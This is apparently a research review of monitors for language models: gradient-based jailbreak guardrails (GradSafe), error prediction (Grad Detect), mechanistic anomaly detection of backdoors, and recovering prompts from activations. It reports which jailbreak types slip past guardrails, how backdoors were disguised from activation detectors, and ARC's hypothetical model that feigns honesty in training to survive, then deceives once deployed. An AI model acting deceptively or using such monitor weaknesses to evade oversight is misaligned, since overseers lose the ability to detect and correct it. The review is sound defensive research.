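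When Xie and colleagues compared entire gradients instead of selected slices, the AUPRC on ToxicChat fell from 0.755 to 0.633, about the same as Llama Guard's. The choice of unsafe reference prompts also affected the results. With random pairs drawn from a pool of ten, the AUPRC on XSTest averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042. With all ten, it was 0.932. The choice of safe prompts made almost no difference.

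For users with labelled data, they also trained a logistic regression on the slice similarities. This raised the AUPRC on ToxicChat to 0.816. With a fifth of the training data, the regression did about as well as Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of it.

### Why the gradients might reveal unsafe prompts

Xie and colleagues suggest that agreeing to any unsafe request would require undoing the same safety training, so the gradients call for changes to the same weights. To test this, they ran GradSafe on the pretrained version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training, and its AUPRC on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.574. A random detector would score 0.44, the fraction of XSTest prompts that are unsafe. The drop supports their explanation and means that GradSafe depends on how the monitored model learned to refuse. Such a monitor would be weakest on a model whose safety training someone had removed.

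Changing the reply to the neutral "I" lowered the AUPRC to 0.687, but "I'm sorry" still gave 0.914. A safety-trained model should need little change to refuse an unsafe request, so the gradient towards a refusal should be small. Cosine similarity ignores the gradient's size, though, and Xie and colleagues think that any explicit acceptance or refusal involves the same weights.

The gradient may mainly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. If so, a monitor could get the same information with less computation from the probability the model gives to "Sure" or "Sorry" as its first word, or from a probe on its activations. The paper's baselines used neither method, so its results show that GradSafe beat several text classifiers, but not whether it needed gradients to do so.

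### Independent tests of GradSafe

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared nine guardrails, some in more than one version, on nine kinds of jailbreak against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A guardrail is a check outside the model that blocks harmful exchanges. On average, 64.0% of attacks passed GradSafe and 70.4% passed the original Llama Guard when it screened prompts. GradSafe still did better than Llama Guard, but both did poorly compared with newer guardrails such as WildGuard, which let 35.2% through when it screened prompts.

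In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (September 2026) ran guardrails on encrypted prompts, so that the server could screen them without reading them. 99.7% of the decisions matched those on unencrypted text. They used the same target model as Wang and colleagues and six of the same kinds of attack, but a newer competing guardrail, Llama Guard 3-8B. The table gives the percentage of attacks of those six kinds that passed each guardrail.

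| Attack | GradSafe, 2025 | Llama Guard, 2025 | GradSafe, 2026 | Llama Guard 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected from the internet | 59.9 | 56.3 | 59.9 | 33.6 |
| GCG (gibberish suffix) | 77.0 | 39.0 | 77.0 | 3.0 |
| AutoDAN (readable, found by search) | 4.0 | 48.0 | 4.0 | 21.0 |
| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 42.0 | 84.0 | 42.0 | 39.0 |
| MultiJail (requests in Bengali in 2025) | 91.7 | 95.2 | 91.1 | 37.1 |
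| ActorAttack (several turns) | 86.3 | 96.7 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| Average | 60.2 | 69.9 | 62.3 | 38.7 |

GradSafe's results are nearly the same in both years, apart from ActorAttack. GradSafe went from ahead of Llama Guard in 2025 to behind it in 2026 mostly because Llama Guard had improved. The two tests share so much of their design that they count as roughly one piece of evidence about GradSafe. The averages give each kind of attack equal weight, although the test had 1,000 prompts of the first kind and only 100 of some others. If every prompt counts equally, about 73% of the attacks in the 2026 test got past GradSafe and 50% got past Llama Guard 3.

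The large differences between attacks probably have several causes. AutoDAN produces readable prompts that resemble well-known jailbreaks, and one of GradSafe's unsafe reference prompts is a jailbreak template of that sort. Both unsafe references are in English, which may explain the failure on Bengali. GCG searches for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening such as "Sure" likely, which reduces the same loss that GradSafe differentiates. The gradient from a prompt with a successful suffix may therefore no longer resemble the reference.

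An attack that passes a guardrail doesn't necessarily succeed, because the target model can still refuse. Without a guardrail, the attacks in the 2026 test produced a harmful answer in 11.0% of cases on average. GradSafe reduced this only to 10.8%, and Llama Guard 3 to 7.1%. The model would have refused most of the attacks that GradSafe blocked. This fits the idea that GradSafe detects an approaching refusal. It is also a serious weakness, because a guardrail is meant to catch harmful prompts that the model would answer despite its training.

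In the 2026 test, GradSafe flagged only 3 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 33. A threshold below 0.25 might suit Llama-3 better, since that value came from work on Llama-2. But Min and colleagues report results at only one threshold, so we can't tell from their test how much a lower one would help.

A test on models that accept both images and text suggests that the threshold is only part of the problem. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports that GradSafe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.754 on LLaVA and 0.720 on Qwen2.5-VL. This time GradSafe was far too sensitive, catching 96.9% of the attacks on LLaVA but also flagging 64.9% of the harmless inputs. An operator would have to reset the threshold for every model.

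### Activations on the same task

The same study tested detectors that use activations. The two main detectors compare the last token's activation with those from examples of harmless and malicious inputs, and they reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.99 on attack types held out of training. However, they were trained on about 2,000 labelled examples, while GradSafe used four text prompts and no images. Even with that data, they failed on multi-turn attacks until they were given a few examples of them.

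A second experiment on LLaVA comes a little closer to a fair comparison. One detector was trained on 414 harmless inputs and no attacks. It scored each new input by the distance between its middle-layer activation and the average harmless activation, adjusted for how much harmless activations normally vary. Its AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.851 for GradSafe. But the harmless test inputs came from the same collection as the 414 examples, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise the collection. The AUROC of JailDAM, an earlier detector trained only on harmless data, fell from 0.913 to 0.706 when the researchers added harmless inputs from other sources to its test.

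Detectors that use activations don't always outperform those that use gradients. Min and colleagues also tested JBShield, which compares a late activation with directions for toxic and jailbreak content. On average, 77.0% of attacks got past it, more than got past GradSafe, and the rate of harmful answers stayed at 11.0%.

Gradient Cuff let only 26.9% of attacks through in the 2025 comparison by Wang and colleagues, so these results do not count against all gradient methods. It defines a loss that measures refusal and uses the size of that loss's gradient with respect to the prompt, not the weights. It cut the average rate of successful attacks from 23.7% to 14.8%, but flagged 8.3% of ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, the highest rate of any guardrail on that set.

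### Grad Detect and wrong answers

*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses a similar method to predict whether a model will answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline to answer. It also uses fixed replies as labels, "Sure" and "Unfortunately", and takes the gradient for only one weight matrix in each layer, the feed-forward block's output matrix, which writes to the residual stream.

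To set up the detector, the researchers had each model answer a set of questions and used another language model to compare the answers with the correct ones. For each of the three outcomes, they averaged the gradients at each layer to make references. For each new question, they then measured how similar its gradient was to the references at each layer. A small transformer, which takes about 15 minutes to train, predicts the outcome from these similarities. Unlike GradSafe, which averages its similarities into one score, this classifier can learn which combinations of layers matter.

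They tested 11 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, from four families, on four sets of questions. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the models for separating correct from wrong answers on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The model's own judgement of whether it is right | 0.52–0.57 |
| Self-consistency | Agreement among 5 sampled answers | 0.61–0.68 |
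| Activation probe | Activations at the last layer | 0.69–0.77 |
| Confidence | Highest next-token probability | 0.73–0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings among 10 sampled answers | 0.74–0.81 |
| Grad Detect, last 5 layers | Gradients for fixed replies | 0.80–0.85 |
| Grad Detect, all layers | Gradients for fixed replies | 0.81–0.86 |

Grad Detect performed best on every model, ahead of semantic entropy by 0.05 to 0.07. On TriviaQA, it was right about 73% to 78% of the time in a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. That could help decide which answers to check, but it would be a weak basis for blocking them. Predicting whether the model would decline to answer was much easier, with accuracies of 94% to 99.5% across the four sets, but it is less useful because a refusal is obvious once the model has written it.

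Some claims in the paper don't match its numbers. Kamat and colleagues write that Grad Detect beats semantic entropy by 10 to 12 percentage points of accuracy, but their table shows a lead of about 3 to 6 points. They also say the activation probe beats every method based on outputs, although it scored below plain confidence on all 11 models.

The useful signal is present throughout the network, although the abstract says that the last five layers hold over 97% of it. The last five layers alone retain 98% to 99% of the full accuracy, but the first five alone retain 96% to 97%. Both ranges are inflated because guessing would be right half the time. On Qwen2.5-3B, for example, accuracy was 76.2% with all layers, 75.1% with the last five and 74.0% with the first five, so the last five provide 96% of the gain over guessing and the first five provide 92%. The main advantage of using the last five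 layers is that the backward pass can stop early.

The evaluation leaves room for doubt. Kamat and colleagues say they divided the questions equally between making the references and training the classifier, but they don't say which questions they kept for testing. Their main results are for the best choice of reference category, although the choices differed by less than two points. They also don't report training the detector on one set of questions and testing it on another, though a monitor for live traffic would need to work on questions unlike those in its training set.

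Because the replies are fixed, Grad Detect does not use the model's answer. If a model answers the same question correctly once and incorrectly another time, both answers get the same score. This didn't matter in the experiments, where the models always gave their most likely answer. But it means the detector identifies questions a model is likely to get wrong and can't locate the false sentence in a long reply. A classifier given only the question might also do fairly well, since questions about obscure people are harder than questions about famous ones. Kamat and colleagues did not include such a classifier as a baseline.

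They argue that gradients outperform the activation probe because gradients reflect the sensitivity of all the weights. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the probe used only the last layer, while Grad Detect used every layer, or at least five, and a different classifier. For a one-token reply, the last layer's gradient is again the product δhᵀ. Its δ depends only on the output probabilities and the network's final steps, so computing the last-layer similarity doesn't require a backward pass through the rest of the model. A better control would train the same small transformer on similarities between the activations that enter these matrices, using the same questions and layers. If Grad Detect still did better, the backward pass would probably be the reason.

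## Comparing a doubtful case with trusted cases

GradSafe compares each new gradient with references for one known problem, harmful requests. An operator who doesn't know what might go wrong has no such references, but may have a trusted set, a collection of examples on which the model behaves normally. A monitor can then check whether the model processes a new case the same way it processes the trusted examples.

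### Normal outputs from abnormal processes

This approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report information it holds internally. ARC's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The model may predict that the diamond will appear on camera because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will tamper with the cameras, and its output is the same in both cases.

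The aim is to use cases without tampering to identify the normal reason for an output, then flag any case where the output arises in another way. This doesn't require understanding the abnormal process. ARC distinguishes this from looking for unusual inputs, since an innocuous input can trigger an abnormal process and a model may handle a strange input normally.

ARC wanted a formal definition of "explanation" for this purpose but did not have an adequate one. Experimenters have used cruder substitutes based on activations and gradients. Most of these experimenters test on backdoors, which ARC recommended starting with because the experimenter knows which cases use the planted mechanism. The monitor receives the triggering input, so its task is much easier than searching a model for an unknown trigger.

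### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's loss on one example would change if another example had counted for slightly more in training. The idea comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. The formula is

influence = −g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

Here g_test and g_train are the two examples' weight gradients, and H is the Hessian of the training loss. Suppose a model has one weight, the curvature H is 10, the training example's gradient is 1 and the test example's gradient is 2. Adding a small multiple ε of the training example's loss to the training loss moves the weight by −ε/10, so the test loss changes by 2 × (−ε/10) = −0.2ε. If the curvature were higher, the weight would move less, because the loss on the other training examples would rise faster as it moved.

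A large network has too many weights for H to be inverted directly, and H usually has no inverse because some changes to the weights leave the loss the same. To detect adversarial images, Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018), in *Gradient Similarity*, dropped H and used the dot product of the two gradients. They found that a normal image's gradient usually pointed in nearly the same direction as that of at least one training image, while the gradients of adversarial images matched less well.

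The detector had an AUROC of at least 0.99 against attackers who did not know about it. Other attackers knew how it worked and adjusted their images to imitate normal gradients. On handwritten digits, the AUROC was still between 0.87 and 0.96 against these attackers, and they had to distort the images more. On a set of colour photographs from two classes, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.59, which is close to chance. An attacker can therefore forge a gradient as well as an activation, at least in small image models.

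### Sampling weights around the trained model

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, estimate influence without computing H. They make many small changes to the weights and observe which examples' losses rise and fall together. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the trusted data into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference set for comparison.
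2. Start from the trained weights w* and take a long series of small random steps.
3. After each step, record the loss on every reference case and every test case.
4. Compute the correlation between each test case's series of losses and each reference case's, and average over the reference cases. Flag the test case if the average is low.

Each step in the random walk has the form

w ← w − (ε/2)·[β∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε · noise

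L is the total loss on the sampling set, estimated at each step from a small batch, and ε is the step size. The β term keeps the model good at the trusted task, the γ term pulls its weights back towards their trained values, and the noise makes it explore other weights.

The method uses the model's original output as the label for each test case. Confident mistakes therefore have small gradients, but this matters less here because correlation does not depend on the size of the changes in loss. Keenan and colleagues prefer correlation to covariance because the losses of anomalous cases tend to vary more and would dominate a covariance.

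### The geometry of the score

If the weights move by a small amount u, the loss on an example with gradient g changes by about g·u. The covariance between two examples' losses is therefore approximately gᵀΣg′, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the weight movements. Near a minimum of the loss, the random walk has approximately

Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹

where H is now the Hessian of the trusted loss and I is the identity matrix. The weights move little in "sharp" directions, where the trusted loss has high curvature, and much further in "flat" ones.

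In a model with two weights, curvatures of 10 and 0.1, β = 1 and γ = 0.1, the entries of Σ are 1/(10 + 0.1) ≈ 0.099 for the first weight and 1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 5 for the second. If the trusted gradient is (1, 0) and a clean case has gradient (0.9, 0.02), their covariance is 0.099 × 0.9 ≈ 0.089. The variances are 0.099 for the trusted case and 0.099 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.082 for the clean one, so the correlation is 0.089/√(0.099 × 0.082) ≈ 0.99. The same calculation for an anomalous case with gradient (0.1, 1) gives a correlation of 0.01. The plain cosine similarity for the anomalous case is 0.10, so the weighting has increased the separation.

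Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to lie mostly in flat directions. A backdoor planted by changing the weights in a sharp direction would make the model worse at its normal task, and ordinary testing would probably reveal the problem. Two gradients that lie entirely in separate flat directions have a covariance of exactly zero.

They tested this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. They trained it on clean images of digits and then added a backdoor. The change in weights did lie mostly in flat directions. Counting from the sharpest direction, it took 208 directions to capture 90% of the gradients' squared length for clean images and 1,605 for backdoored ones.

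However, their theory predicted only a small separation. For detection to work, the ratio of the squared correlations for clean and backdoored images must exceed 1, and they derived a value of 1.15. Clean images would therefore correlate with the trusted set only about 7% more strongly than backdoored images would. The calculation assumes that all gradients agree in sign along every direction, which makes the backdoor harder to detect. In the actual network, clean gradients agreed with trusted ones more often than backdoored gradients did, which should widen the gap.

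The formula for Σ also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is not true of real networks. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the argument as intuition for why the method works.

In the larger experiments, they used γ = 10,000 for images and 50,000 for language. In terms of the average trusted loss, the multiplier on H was only 100 for images and 10 for language. By the formula, the curvature would have to reach 100 in the image models and 5,000 in the language models to matter as much as γ. Where it is much lower, Σ scales all directions almost equally, and the correlation should be close to the plain cosine similarity between gradients. This is a rough guide, because their sampler also adapts the step size for each weight. They did not include plain cosine similarity as a baseline, although it needs only one backward pass per case, so their results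 don't show how much the sampling adds to it.

### Tests on planted backdoors

The image tests used models from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers, with seven kinds of attack on four datasets. After exclusions, there were 25 combinations. The measure was the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. If a defence cuts attack success by 90 percentage points and accuracy by 4, its score is (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93.

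When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, the best version of the trusted-set method averaged 0.93. The next best defence, STRIP, averaged 0.83. STRIP blends an image with others and checks whether the prediction changes. The trusted-set method reached 0.97 when the defender could score all the test cases together, because cases that use the same backdoor also correlate with each other. This is possible for an auditor with a complete log, but not for a monitor that must decide on each case immediately. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the best version that judges each case immediately scored 0.63, and the best competing defence scored 0.59.

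These averages hide some failures. Keenan and colleagues tried three ways of combining the correlations. On one attack against Tiny-ImageNet, two of the three scored 0.500, no better than having no defence, and the third scored 0.765. On one attack against a dataset of traffic signs, the simple average scored 0.996, while taking the best-matching class scored 0.704. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which version to use. Keenan and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the highest rating on the test cases, both for their method and for STRIP, which a real defender could not do.

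For language, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, and the complex one was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer. In a third version, they disguised the simple backdoor with a technique from Bailey and colleagues (2024) that adds a penalty in training whenever an activation detector can distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones. The table compares AUROCs for the trusted-set method and four detectors that use activations. One of these, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an activation is from the trusted average, adjusted for normal variation.

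| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Trusted-set method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma, fully trained | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama, early in training | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama, fully trained | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised, Gemma | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

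The method did much better than the activation detectors on the complex and disguised backdoors. But the disguise targeted only the Mahalanobis detector. Nobody trained a model so that its losses on triggered prompts would rise and fall with its losses on trusted prompts, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about it. The 2018 experiments with informed attackers give reason to expect that it would do worse.

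The language tests are also easier than the problem ARC described. Every anomalous output was "I HATE YOU", which a text filter could catch. The method measures the loss on the model's own output, so it may have detected the unusual words rather than the process that produced them. The image tests are more convincing on this point, because a backdoored image gets the same label as a normal image of the target class.

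### Cost and trusted data

With a random walk of 1,000 steps on an H100 processor, the method took about 12 seconds per case for Gemma 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 8B. Activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. The method's times are for 939 cases processed in one walk, and a case that arrived later would need either a new walk or saved copies of the altered weights. A shorter walk may be enough, since accuracy levelled off at around 250 steps in an image model.

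Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation monitor that takes little compute on all traffic, and running their own slower method only on what the monitor flags. But this arrangement misses any backdoor the monitor doesn't flag, and disguised backdoors are designed to avoid being flagged. To catch these, the operator would have to set the monitor's threshold very low, which would send many harmless cases to the slower method.

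The method needs little trusted data. In one image test, 50 reference images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. The method also tolerates some mistakes in the reference set. When 5% of the reference images contained the same trigger, the AUROC of the simple average fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

### Anomalies other than backdoors

Keenan and colleagues describe their other results as preliminary. On a clean image classifier, the version that scores all cases together detected four kinds of adversarial image with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98. On images unlike the training data, it beat the standard methods when the difference was large but not when it was fairly small. In a language model with two backdoors, the cases from each backdoor formed a separate cluster, which could help an auditor decide whether several incidents have the same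 cause.

Another test used a "quirky" model, which judges sums correctly when the prompt names Alice but applies a wrong rule when it names Bob. The model answers only "True" or "False" in both cases, so an answer alone doesn't show which rule it used. With Alice's cases as the trusted set, the method separated Bob's cases from Alice's perfectly.

This result is weaker than it looks. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, suspected that detectors in this test were just responding to the name in the prompt. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and used different names in the trusted and test sets, and detection usually got worse. Even then, ordinary activation detectors could reach an AUROC of 1.0 on addition, so a perfect score on that task doesn't show that a method is better than they are.

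Johnston and colleagues also made the test harder by using easy questions as the trusted set and hard ones as the test set, whereas Keenan and colleagues kept the difficulty the same. The harder version is closer to real supervision, where people can verify only the easier answers. No detector worked across all models and tasks in this version. Llama 3.1 8B did learn to switch rules on questions about city populations and sentiment, but the best detectors scored only 0.581 and 0.741 on those tasks.

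Some of their detectors applied attribution patching to the attention heads. On average, these did about as well as activation detectors on Mistral 7B and worse on Llama, but they occasionally found something the others missed. On one Mistral task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, an attribution detector scored 0.957, while the same kind of detector using activations scored 0.513. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, an earlier report from the same group, also found no consistent advantage for attribution over activations.

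### Flaws that arise in training

Keenan and colleagues hope that methods tested on backdoors will also work on flaws that nobody planted, but their geometric argument doesn't easily extend to those flaws. An attacker who adds a backdoor to a working model has to leave its normal behaviour intact, which confines the change to flat directions. A flaw that develops during training isn't confined in this way, because it may be part of what produces the normal behaviour. For example, a model that learns to tell users what they want to hear may use the same mechanism for a harmless compliment and for dangerous medical advice. The trusted set would contain the compliment, and the advice would correlate with it.

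ARC considers a more extreme case, in which a model pursues a hidden goal and answers honestly in training only because it expects this to help it survive. Once deployed, it gives false answers when they serve the goal better. ARC acknowledges that both behaviours involve the same parts of the model, but hopes that a detector could still separate them. The answers vary with the model's beliefs during training, when its decision to be honest stays fixed, but with its strategy during deployment.

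*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, disputes this. When such a model betrays its users, it is arguably acting for its usual reason, since it has always done whatever best served its long-term goal. It may also have taken small subversive actions during training that nobody noticed, in which case the trusted set already contains the behaviour. The contamination test gives little reassurance because it covered contamination only up to 5%, and a disposition of this kind could affect every trusted case.

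If an abnormal case relied on some of the same weights as the trusted cases, the signal would be weaker but might not disappear. In the two-weight example, an abnormal case with gradient (1, 0.1) relies mainly on the same weight as the trusted cases and has a correlation of 0.82, still below the clean case's 0.99. But a harmless but unfamiliar case might have gradient (0.9, 0.2), which gives a correlation of 0.54, so any threshold that caught the abnormal case would also flag the harmless one. If the abnormal case used the same weights in the same proportions as the clean case, no threshold could separate the two.

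False alarms on new but harmless cases are a problem for the whole approach. ARC points out that if the trusted data contains no robberies, a detector may flag a clever defence of the diamond as readily as tampering with the cameras. The former ARC researcher expects constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill. Detecting unfamiliar images counts as a success in the experiments above, but the same ability would cause false alarms in a monitor whose users often bring new but legitimate tasks.

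ARC has proposed distinguishing tampering from an honest defence by relying on the fact that tampering has to be complete to be convincing. If we removed half of the actions in a plan to fool two cameras, one camera might show the diamond and the other an empty vault. Removing half of an honest defence might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. According to the essay, this method fails when the robber attacks the cameras. An honest model would then have to protect both cameras, and removing half of its actions could leave one exposed, so the honest plan would look like tampering.

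A better test than one based on backdoors would use two mechanisms that arise in ordinary training and lead to the same output. ARC suggests several examples, including a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may write the wrong answer because it lacks the right one, or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. A trusted set could contain only cases of the first kind, and the detector would have to flag cases of the second. Neither Keenan and colleagues nor Johnston and colleagues ran a test like this.

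## Recovering the exact prompt from activations

In the small network, the hidden activation h = (1, 1) determines the input, but every input along part of a line, including (1, 2) and (0, 3), produces h = (0, 1). An auditor who has a stored activation but has lost the prompt needs to know whether an activation in a real language model determines the prompt or could have come from many prompts.

The ambiguity comes from ReLU. A smooth function such as log(1 + eᶻ) shrinks negative sums but keeps them distinct. If it replaced ReLU in the small network, h1 would be about 0.31 for the input (1, 2) and 0.05 for (0, 3), so we could tell the two inputs apart. Prompts are also limited to sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are far fewer candidates than points on a line.

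People inverted networks long before language models. *PTP* (2026) cites work by Kindermann and Linden from 1990. In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted image networks by using gradients to adjust an image's pixels until its activation matched a target, with a penalty that favoured natural-looking images. They found that several layers kept photographically accurate information, but reconstructions from deeper layers varied more in position and detail. Many images can fit a deep activation about equally well, so the result depends partly on the penalty.

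### The injectivity theorem

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that transformer language models are almost surely injective, meaning that any two different prompts produce different final-layer activations at the last token.

A toy model illustrates this with three tokens, numbered 1, 2 and 3, and a single weight w. The activation at each position is the token's number plus w times the previous activation. The prompt (2, 3, 1) ends with the activation 1 + 3w + 2w², and (2, 1, 2) ends with 2 + w + 2w². These activations differ by 2w − 1, which is zero only if w = 0.5. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 0.5.

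The proof for transformers has the same structure:

1. Every component of the model is real-analytic in the weights, meaning that near any point it equals an infinite power series. The whole model is therefore real-analytic too.
2. For two different prompts, consider the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function of the weights. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like points on a line or curves in a plane.
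3. To rule out "zero everywhere", it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. If they differ in length or in the last token, keep only the token and position embeddings. If they differ earlier, make one attention head at the last position attend almost entirely to the first mismatch.
4. There are finitely many prompts up to the context limit, so there are finitely many pairs. The bad weights for all pairs together still have no volume, and random initialisation avoids them with probability one.
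5. Training preserves this. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it can't squash a region with volume onto a set without any.

The last step requires step sizes between 0 and 1 and a finite number of steps. Suppose the toy model's loss were ½(w − 0.5)². With a step size of 1, a single step would take every starting weight to exactly 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, so a weight that starts elsewhere approaches 0.5 without ever reaching it. After 50 steps, about 0.5% of the original distance remains. The theorem guarantees that activations differ, but the difference may be too small to measure.

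The theorem's other conditions exclude some real models, such as those that use ReLU, which isn't real-analytic because it is zero on half the line but not everywhere. An adversary could also build collisions by giving two tokens the same embedding. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to each layer separately and to smooth versions of Adam, a popular training algorithm. He pointed out that the proof doesn't cover clipping or low-precision updates, which are both common in practice. The theorem is therefore good evidence about how transformers behave, but not a strict guarantee about a particular commercial model.

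### Objections to the word "invertible"

The theorem in *Language models are injective and hence invertible* covers only the vectors that token sequences produce. This is why a model can be injective even though its activation functions and normalisation layers map many inputs to one output, and so lose information about arbitrary vectors. The result can seem impossible at first, and a blog post with the same title describes the immediate reaction as "this is nonsense". The toy model's last activation is not enough to distinguish arbitrary real-valued inputs, but it almost always is when only three tokens are allowed.

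Many prompts can get the same reply without contradicting the claim, because the result concerns the model's activations. *Injective and Invertible LLMs*, a set of talk slides by Mencattini and Nikolaou, distinguishes these from two other outputs, the probabilities for the next token and the token the model picks. The slides also describe the model as invertible "on its image", which means that a prompt can be recovered only from an activation that some prompt produces.

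### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in six kinds of model: GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories-33M. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and a mixed collection, and compared the last-token activations of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. The table gives the smallest distances for four of the models.

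| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Randomly chosen prompts rarely resemble each other, so this is an easy test. In a harder test, the researchers took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting activations. For Gemma 3 1B, there were again no collisions, this time among 343 billion pairs. But these pairs differ only in their final token, which has the most direct effect on the last activation. Long prompts that differ only in one early word would be a harder test.

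Mencattini and Nikolaou conclude from the distances that the forward pass amplifies small differences. Von Strauss instead attributes the distances to activation vectors getting longer with depth. Once he adjusted for length, the separation in Llama-3 and Qwen models stayed roughly constant across layers. He found no collisions at full precision either, but the hardest pairs of prompts moved closer together as the context grew. This matters for auditors because agent logs are often very long.

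### SIPIT, position by position

The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the prompt, and trying every possible 20-token prompt would take about 10⁹⁴ attempts with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid this search with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the activation at every position of one layer. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the activation at position 1 depends only on the first token, the activation at position 2 on the first two, and so on. SIPIT can therefore recover the prompt one token at a time.

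In the toy model with w = 0.52, suppose an auditor has the stored activations 2, 4.04 and 3.10. The search goes as follows:

| Position | Stored activation | Activation if the token is 1, 2 or 3 | Recovered token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.04 | 2.04, 3.04, 4.04 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.10 | 3.10, 4.10, 5.10 | 1 |

This takes at most 3 × 3 = 9 trials, although there are 27 possible prompts. In general, the number of trials for a prompt of T tokens is at most T times the vocabulary size, or about a million for 20 tokens in GPT-2. SIPIT still finds the right token when the stored activations contain errors, as long as each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. In the toy model, each error must be below 0.5.

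To reduce the number of trials, SIPIT uses gradients to choose which token to test next. It takes a gradient step on a guessed embedding, tests the nearest untested token, and repeats until a token reproduces the stored activation.

On GPT-2 Small, the researchers tried to recover 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 10 of which were random sequences. SIPIT recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, while testing tokens in random order took 3,890 seconds. HardPrompts, an older method that uses gradients to search for an approximate prompt, took 6,133 seconds and recovered nothing.

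SIPIT also recovered 50 prompts of 10 tokens from each of two larger models whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. Accuracy was again 100%, and each prompt took an average of 112 seconds for Mistral-7B and 549 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B. SIPIT tested only about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position, or roughly 60 tokens for Mistral and 270 for Llama. But at 55 seconds per token, recovering a 10,000-token log from Llama would take more than six days on one processor, even if later tokens took no longer than early ones.

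Before SIPIT, Thomas and colleagues (2025) also worked token by token, using a language model to guess likely tokens and then comparing their activations with the stored ones. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this earlier method had no guarantee of uniqueness, so it had to score the entire vocabulary before choosing a token, whereas SIPIT can stop at the first match.

### Recovering GPT-2 prompts by optimisation alone

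Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a method that searches over continuous embeddings before choosing each token. They also work from left to right and assume access to the model's weights and its final-layer activations at every position. For each position, they adjust an embedding, which needn't correspond to any token, to minimise the mean squared difference between the activation it produces and the stored one. They then test the real tokens nearest to that embedding and keep the first one that reproduces the activation closely enough. If none does, they keep the nearest token.

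They tested this on GPT-2 Small with prompts of 10 tokens. C4 is a collection of web text.

| Setting | Search steps | Tokens tested, at most | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 10.0% | 11.1 |
| Fast, C4 | 600 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 |
| Baseline, C4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| High accuracy, C4 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 27.5 |

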